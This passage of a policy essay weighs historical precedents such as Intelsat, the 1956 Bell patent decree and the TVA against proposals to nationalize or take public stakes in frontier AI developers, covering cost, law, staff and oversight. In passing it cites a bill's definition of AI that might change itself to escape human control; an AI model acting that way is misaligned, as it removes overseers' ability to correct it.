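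The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, enough to block any decision. To pass the most important decisions, it needed support from members with another 12.5 percent. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could then pass such a decision over European opposition.

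Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. New agreements in 1973 limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes and began to move management from Comsat to Intelsat. Later, regional satellites and fiber-optic cables took much of its business, and its members privatized it in 2001.

A report by Forethought, a research organization, suggests Intelsat as a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The aim would be to keep the United States in charge while giving its allies real influence. The report does not argue that such a project is a good idea. Forethought's later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, goes further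 by giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI.

Votes in proportion to use would suit AI less well than satellites. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes most of the chips. Both have small populations, so they would probably get few votes, while India, with its very large number of chatbot users, could get many more. Forethought leaves the voting formula open. A formula that also counted contributions to the chip supply would better match what the project needed from its members.

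### Bell's telephone patents

AT&T's telephone customers paid for most of the research at Bell Labs, the company's laboratory, through their phone bills, and the military paid for a good deal of it. AT&T owned the resulting patents, including those on the transistor, the tiny switch that all modern computers depend on. It also owned Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent of American telephone equipment. Together these businesses formed the Bell System.

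In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department lobbied against a breakup because it relied on Bell Labs for research. The two sides settled in January 1956 by agreeing to a court order called a consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications. It also had to license 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force, for free to nearly any company that asked. AT&T could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents.

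The government got no money from the decree and no veto over AT&T's products. In 1954, AT&T had offered to license its patents to end the case, and its shares gained about 11 percent relative to other large companies around the start of the settlement talks. Investors apparently thought that sharing the patents would hurt AT&T much less than a breakup.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors benefited. They counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, because a new patent normally cites the earlier patents it builds on. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 other patents from the same years and technical fields that had received the same number of citations before 1949.

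Until 1954 the two groups received citations at about the same rate. From 1955, when companies could already expect free licenses, Bell's patents received more. By the study's estimate, 100 Bell patents received about 13.5 citations a year, 17 percent more than the roughly 11.5 they would have received without the decree. The difference faded around 1960, when the typical patent in the sample expired.

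Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for everyone else. Four large companies that already had access to the patents, including General Electric and RCA, did not cite them more, so a general boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the result. Watzinger and colleagues estimate the extra inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money, though this assumes nobody would have made any of them without the decree.

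The decree failed in telephone equipment, the market it was meant to open, where inventors did not build on Bell's patents any more than before. Bell's local phone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor with free patents had almost nobody to sell to. In other industries, where Bell did not control the customers, the benefit lasted. Watzinger and colleagues reached the same two conclusions in the version they published in 2020.

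This evidence is useful to anyone who wants to make AI developers share their technology. If a court made Google give its best model to startups, Google could still put its own version into its search engine and Android phones, and the startups might struggle to reach those users. They would probably do better in fields where Google sells little, such as software for dentists.

The decree is weaker evidence that sharing does not reduce investment. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, but AT&T was a regulated monopoly that could expect to recover its research costs from customers, which no AI developer can. The free licenses also covered only patents AT&T already had, so it could still profit from its next invention, unlike a developer that had to publish every new model at once.

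Bell Labs, America's leading telecommunications laboratory, belonged to a private company. Schneier and Sanders count telecommunications among the successes of the country's public research institutions, and the government did contribute, but the decree is a better precedent for opening up private research than for replacing it with public research.

### Public power

In the 1930s only about 10 percent of rural Americans had electricity, because private utilities did not expect to profit from running lines to scattered farms. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as a federal corporation to control floods, build dams and sell power across a poor region of the South. Taxpayers financed the early dams, but the TVA now pays for its power system with revenue from electricity sales and bonds.

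The federal government owned the dams and the main transmission lines, while towns and cooperatives usually owned the local wires. President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935, and it made low-interest loans to customer-owned cooperatives elsewhere in the country. By the mid-1950s, more than nine in ten American farms had electricity.

*Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) describes how private utilities fought back with lawsuits and with "spite lines", which they built to stop cooperatives from forming. After the main lawsuit failed, the TVA bought out its largest private competitor in Tennessee for about $79 million in 1939. Families living where the TVA wanted a reservoir had less bargaining power. Its Norris Dam displaced more than 15,000 people, and sharecroppers and tenant farmers among them received nothing.

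The TVA could limit what local distributors charged for its power, and anyone building a dam or dock on the Tennessee River or its tributaries still needs its approval. It had no veto over private utilities elsewhere. Roosevelt hoped it would influence them by example, as a "yardstick" for judging whether their prices were fair.

Economists disagree about how much the TVA helped the region. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found in 2014 that it moved workers from farms into better-paid factory jobs, and that the manufacturing gains continued after its large federal subsidies ended. Carl Kitchens, who studied only its electricity, found the same year that counties with TVA power developed no faster than similar counties without it. The roads, flood control and other investments may therefore have mattered more than the power.

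Gioino starts from the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of AI with electricity and uses this history to argue that Senator Sanders' plan for a public stake in AI has American precedents. Sanders bases his case mainly on humanity's collective knowledge. The TVA is also an odd precedent for his bill, because the government built or bought the TVA's plants, whereas the bill would take half of each company without paying.

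Schneier and Sanders would separate the running of AI models from research, and manage the data centers like public water or power utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. The utility comparison fits data centers better than frontier models, which may be out of date within a year. Like Norris Dam, which has produced power since 1936, a building with a grid connection can be useful for decades, even if its owner has to replace the chips every few years.

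Access is also a smaller problem for AI than it was for electricity. A farm without a power line could not buy electricity from the grid, while anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot. Researchers who cannot afford enough computing power to study or build large models are more like those farmers. The government could finance shared facilities for them, as it did for farmers, without taking over any company.

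A public AI developer could also publish its costs as a yardstick, so that customers and regulators could judge whether private companies were overcharging. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. A yardstick would be most useful if a few companies came to dominate AI. At the moment, OpenAI is cutting its prices and other developers give capable models away.

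### How closely do these cases resemble AI?

Each row of the table lists a feature of frontier AI. The other columns show whether each earlier technology had that feature when the government intervened.

| Feature of frontier AI | Nuclear energy, 1946 | Satellites, 1962 | Bell patents, 1956 | Electricity, 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies made most of the large investments | No | Partly: AT&T invested alongside the government | Yes, with military help | Yes |
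| The state does not own a scarce input | No: it owned the fuel | No: it owned the rockets | Yes | Partly: it controlled the river but not the coal |
| A thief could use a copy almost at once | No: making a bomb took huge factories | No | Partly: anyone could read the patents, but production took skill | No |
| Products go out of date within months | No | No | No | No |
| A large civilian market already exists | No | Yes, for long-distance calls | Yes | Yes |

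The Bell patents have the most in common with AI, and nuclear energy in 1946 has the least. This is a problem for proposals modeled on the Manhattan Project. The government owned the bomb program largely because it paid for it. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing are more than 20 times the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

Owning a scarce input let the government set terms without taking anyone's property. A company that wanted to run a reactor had to lease the AEC's fuel, and Comsat needed a government rocket. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, but Forethought points out that private owners hold almost all of them. The government can restrict exports of these chips, but this gives it little control over an American company that uses them at home. Its shares in Intel add little to that control, since TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips.

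If the government built large data centers and rented them to developers, it could require safety tests or free access for hospitals as a condition of the lease. But developers that disliked the terms could rent elsewhere, so the government would need either very large facilities or very low prices.

Copying is a more serious danger with AI than it was with nuclear technology. Some nuclear leaks were punishable by death, yet spies still helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949. The Soviets had to build reactors and factories, however, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with many member countries could keep its technology from spreading, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea. Giving only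 a few founding members full access, as Forethought suggests, would reduce the risk, but every country with a copy would still need excellent security.

The Bell decree avoided this danger because it gave companies legal permission to use inventions already described in public patents. An order to share a model's weights would reveal a secret.

AI also changes much faster than any of these technologies did. The case against AT&T took seven years, and many of the patents still had several years left when it ended. A seven-year case over an AI model would end long after the developer had stopped selling it. Intelsat took only two years to negotiate, partly because its founders accepted a temporary agreement and left the hardest questions for later. Congress could similarly pass an AI law that expires after a few years, as the nuclear patent rule did, and renew it if it works.

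Whether a market already exists affects what investors can fairly expect. In 1946 there was no nuclear power industry to take over. Satellites had a ready market in long-distance calls, but people who eagerly bought Comsat shares in 1964 knew that the president would appoint three of the directors. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic accepted no such condition. The government could still offer Comsat's terms to developers that want something from it in future, such as federal land for a data center or a large loan.

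## What would full nationalization require?

To nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic, the US government would need an act of Congress, about $2.65 trillion at early December prices, and researchers willing to work for it. It would also take on Anthropic's commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Google, Meta and SpaceX would still be building their own frontier models.

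### Who has proposed it?

Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors give up on them. They doubt that either company will ever earn steady profits, because a model is expensive to train, goes out of date within months, and competes with free models that are only a few months behind. Many people would miss ChatGPT and Claude if the companies collapsed, so Schneier and Sanders say the government should "catch the companies as they fall". Public managers could then refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data, and stop competing to build ever larger models.

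One of their reasons weakens the case for the plan. If free models are nearly as good as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic sell, the public would lose little when the companies failed. A rescue would make more sense if the free models depend on the paid ones. Some may, since Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers.

Investors are still backing Anthropic, which raised over $107 billion when it went public on November 19, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI is having more trouble raising money. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion, but it then lowered its target to $20 billion and gave investors more time to join (Exame, *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*, 2026).

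Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to take over AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, who "should get nothing" when the public takes it from them. He thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, calls for a study of nationalization but would not give the Energy Department power to take over a company. Under the U.S. Senate text, the department's testing program would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Officials might have to start planning sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because the bill's definition covers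 AI that only matches people at most mental tasks, if it can also work independently for long periods and might be able to change itself to escape human control. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the senators defend planning for extreme scenarios as a strength of the bill. They have a good point, since officials would probably design a takeover badly if they started during an emergency.

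Some executives take the idea seriously. In March, Altman said it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, though he thought this unlikely (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software company Palantir, opposes nationalization but says its supporters have momentum. Lichtenberg reports that Karp had spent six months warning other executives about it and blames companies that boast about replacing workers with AI.

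### Could the president act alone?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power to do this. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Since Truman could not take steel mills in wartime, a president would have great difficulty taking an AI company without a new law.

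The Defense Production Act would not solve this problem for Ackerman. It once authorized the president to requisition property needed for defense, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A 1948 law on the military draft still lets the president take over a company's plant, with fair compensation, if the company refuses an order for articles or materials meant exclusively for the armed forces. A president might try this against a developer that turned down a military contract, but the law fits a weapons factory much better than an online service with a billion civilian users.

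Congress could authorize a temporary takeover. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and the government ran them until March 1920. Congress paid the owners a yearly rent based on their average operating income over three earlier years. Under that formula, Anthropic's owners would receive nothing. The company had its first operating profit this spring and lost $567 million the following quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*. A court would almost certainly reject that as too low, because investors value Anthropic for the profits they expect it to make.

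### How much would the owners get?

At the start of December, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion and OpenAI was looking for investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Exame. Buying both companies at those valuations would cost about $2.65 trillion, which is more than a third of annual federal spending, or about $7,700 per resident. If the government borrowed the money at 4 percent, the interest would be $106 billion a year, more than half of the federal research budget that Schneier and Sanders cite. The government would recover some of the price at once, because Anthropic probably has more than $200 billion in cash after its share sale.

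The cost would also depend heavily on the valuation date a court chose. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, the opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion. Within two weeks, its value had fallen by $600 billion.

Much of the compensation would go to people and companies that supporters of nationalization do not want to enrich. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times, so they would receive about $140 billion. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Google could spend the government's payment for its shares on models that compete with the government's.

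Ackerman would avoid all this by paying nothing, but the Takings Clause requires compensation. France had a similar problem when it nationalized five industrial groups and dozens of banks. In January 1982 its Constitutional Council blocked the first version of the law, partly because the compensation was too low, and parliament had to offer more. The next government began selling the companies in 1986.

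A takeover after a crash would be much cheaper. If both companies lost 90 percent of their value, the government could buy them for $265 billion. If they went bankrupt, the shareholders might get nothing, although lenders and suppliers would still have claims. But investors who expected a cheap takeover would try to sell beforehand, which could cause the crash. An administration that wanted a lower price could also push the companies' value down by delaying their models.

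### The contracts and lawsuits would come too

Adding Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments to the price of its shares would overstate the cost of a takeover, because investors already account for the commitments when they value the company, and Anthropic gets computing capacity in return. But after a takeover, taxpayers would bear the loss if customers did not need all that capacity.

Anthropic has enough cash to pay the roughly $70 billion due within a year, but later payments will be harder to meet. According to the Hindustan Times, the largest commitments include about $161 billion of equipment leases linked to Broadcom and $121 billion to Google. The $895 billion excludes at least $125 billion more that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* says that Anthropic cannot cancel many of its computing contracts.

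This is a problem for anyone who wants the government to take over AI companies in order to slow them down. Schneier and Sanders would limit how much computing goes into training new models. If a nationalized Anthropic did that, it would have to find another use for its computers or pay for idle machines. It could let hospitals and universities use the computers, but it would need money from Congress to replace the lost sales.

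Schneier and Sanders also want to run the companies' computing like a public utility, but buying OpenAI and Anthropic would often give the government only leases on data centers, not ownership of them. Anthropic depends on cloud providers that also sell competing models (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, is one of its largest suppliers. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available, under contracts that run into 2029 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). The government would have to keep renting from SpaceX or buy data centers as well.

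The new organization's legal form would also affect how far ahead it could reserve computing. Anthropic usually reserves it 12 to 18 months ahead, but federal agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. A government corporation funded by its own sales, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's power business is, would have more freedom than an ordinary agency.

Lawsuits would also stay with the companies. Karp claims that AI executives have started talking about government involvement to escape legal liability, such as for copyright infringement, and to secure their finances. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports this claim but notes that neither Amodei nor Altman had called for nationalization in the statements it discusses. Karp is right that a takeover could help the owners, who would leave with cash. If damages later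 exceeded the amount assumed in the purchase price, taxpayers would pay the difference.

### Would the researchers stay?

Compensation would make it easier for researchers to leave. Many employees own shares, and the government would have to pay cash for them.

After full nationalization, there would be no company shares to offer employees as a reason to stay. Anthropic has set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new employee plan, according to the Hindustan Times. At the $83 per share that investors paid in November, all of them would be worth about $245 billion. Most federal civil servants cannot earn a salary of more than about $200,000 a year.

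Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave if their pay fell to civil service levels. Fewer would leave if the government took over after a crash, when other AI companies had less money to hire them. During a boom, Google or a new startup could recruit whole teams. The government could keep more researchers by contracting a university or company to run the laboratory, which would allow higher pay.

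### Google, Meta and SpaceX

In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If Congress nationalized only OpenAI and Anthropic, Google would have fewer private competitors and a strong incentive to keep expanding.

To nationalize the whole frontier, Congress would have to choose between two expensive options. Buying all of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX would probably more than double the total cost, and the government would also own businesses such as Instagram and SpaceX's rocket business. Buying only their AI divisions would cost less, but would require the same difficult separations as Sanders' bill. The government would also have to forbid the companies from using the money to build new AI divisions.

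### Would public ownership end the race?

Supporters of public control can cite the companies' own warnings. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies going public commonly list many risks, as finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS, but few mention the survival of humanity. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic would not slow its development alone, because it thinks a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. It also expects to lose to rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI.

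The argument for nationalization is that a single public owner would face no American competitors, so it could spend an extra six months on testing and move its best researchers from new products to safety.

But the government could slow all the companies by law without buying any of them. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that builds its own successors would apply to every frontier company, and enforcing it would cost far less than $2.65 trillion. Ownership would help where officials cannot specify in advance what they want. For example, a regulator cannot easily make researchers care about the result of a test it orders their company to run.

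Public ownership also would not remove foreign competition. The US government had a monopoly on nuclear weapons at home, but its stockpile still grew from about ten in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967 because it was racing the Soviet Union. A president who feared losing to China might push a national AI laboratory to develop AI faster than the private laboratories it replaced. Nationalization would slow AI development only if the government wanted to slow it, and the US government has mostly wanted to speed it up.

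### What do studies of state ownership show?

Adam Thierer expects nationalization to harm innovation. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition between companies shows which ideas work, whereas under state ownership officials would decide which companies and technical methods to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Thierer applies the same objection to what he calls "soft" nationalization, including small public stakes. This extends the objection too far, because a government with 5 percent of a company in non-voting shares would not choose the company's technical methods.

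In 1998 the economist Andrei Shleifer made the case for private ownership more precisely. He argued that private owners try harder to improve products and cut costs because they keep the gains, and that governments can usually pursue social goals through contracts and regulation. He thought state ownership was likely to be better only when several conditions hold together, and frontier AI meets some of them.

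| Shleifer's condition for state ownership | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Private owners can save money by lowering quality in ways a contract cannot prevent | Yes: a developer can neglect safety work that no official knew to ask for |
| Innovation is relatively unimportant | No, unless the government wants to slow it |
| Competition is weak and customers cannot choose well | Partly: customers can switch, but the victims of someone else's AI cannot |
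| Suppliers have little reason to protect their reputation | Partly: a scandal would cost a developer customers, but after a catastrophe that is too late |

By this reasoning, the case for nationalization depends on how dangerous the next models are. Private ownership is clearly better if the main risk is that chatbots will be expensive or mediocre, but the first condition matters much more than the rest if a hidden safety failure could kill millions of people.

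In a 2001 review of dozens of privatization studies, William Megginson and Jeffry Netter concluded that private companies are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones, and that companies usually improve after governments sell them. But higher profits do not always benefit society. Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes found in 1999 that privatized Mexican companies became much more profitable, but about a tenth of the increase in profit came from higher prices and a third came at the expense of workers who lost their jobs.

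Later reviews are less favorable to private ownership. Saul Estrin and colleagues found in 2009 that formerly communist countries gained most when foreign investors bought state companies, while sales to domestic owners had smaller and sometimes negative effects. Holger Mühlenkamp reviewed the wider evidence in 2015 and found no general efficiency advantage for private companies. Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner reached a similar result for water and waste services in 2010.

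These studies give a modest reason to expect a nationalized AI company to be slower and less efficient. Most follow companies that were privatized, mainly sellers of things like telephone service, steel or electricity. A government that took over a five-year-old company that releases a new product every few months might do much worse than the average state telephone company. The studies measure profit, output and cost, so we cannot infer from them whether a public developer would be safer.

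### Who would check the government?

If the government had owned Anthropic when the Pentagon demanded that it drop its limits on Claude, the defense secretary could have settled the matter with the president, and the public might never have heard about it. David Sacks fears that nationalization would lead to a "CCP-style social credit system", in which the state uses AI to monitor and rank citizens, as the Chinese Communist Party is often accused of doing (Lichtenberg). Government ownership would remove a supplier that could refuse to help with such surveillance, though it would not make the surveillance legal.

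The danger grows as AI does more of the government's work. Leaders who want to break the law normally need thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some refuse. A president who controlled the only frontier models and could have them retrained to obey would need fewer people.

Nationalization could also make courts a weaker check on the developer. People can sue a private company whose product harms them, but the federal government is immune from many lawsuits. Families who lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada sued over their cancers, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the law protects the government from claims over its policy choices. Congress did not create a compensation program until 1990. Regulators might also be more lenient with a nationalized developer, as they seem to be with publicly owned power plants and hospitals.

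Supporters can answer that private control is hardly democratic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and together with other employees they can overrule its independent trust. Voters cannot remove Dario Amodei as they can a president. A publicly owned organization can also remain independent of the government. The BBC has belonged to the British public since 1927 and often embarrasses the government. It can do so partly because a royal charter protects it and households fund it through a separate fee.

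The American record is less reassuring. Federal law protects journalists at Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, from political interference, but in March 2025 the Trump administration put nearly all of its roughly 1,300 staff on leave. A state-owned ChatGPT would reach over a billion people a week, so an administration would have more reason to influence it than Voice of America.

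Amodei accepts part of the argument for public control. In a September interview with CBS, he said he found it "very strange" that private companies were developing advanced AI, Xataka reports. Asked whether he would hand Anthropic over, he said "I don't know about handing over" and suggested "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

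Joint governance would make it harder for one president to misuse the models, since other countries could object. But Amodei expects it to take years to arrange, and he has not explained which governments would take part or what they could veto. *Obsolete* objects that Amodei would give the public a say only in how companies build a technology that could replace human workers, and argues that voters should first decide whether anyone builds it. Nationalization would not answer that objection unless Congress also told the new owner when to stop development.
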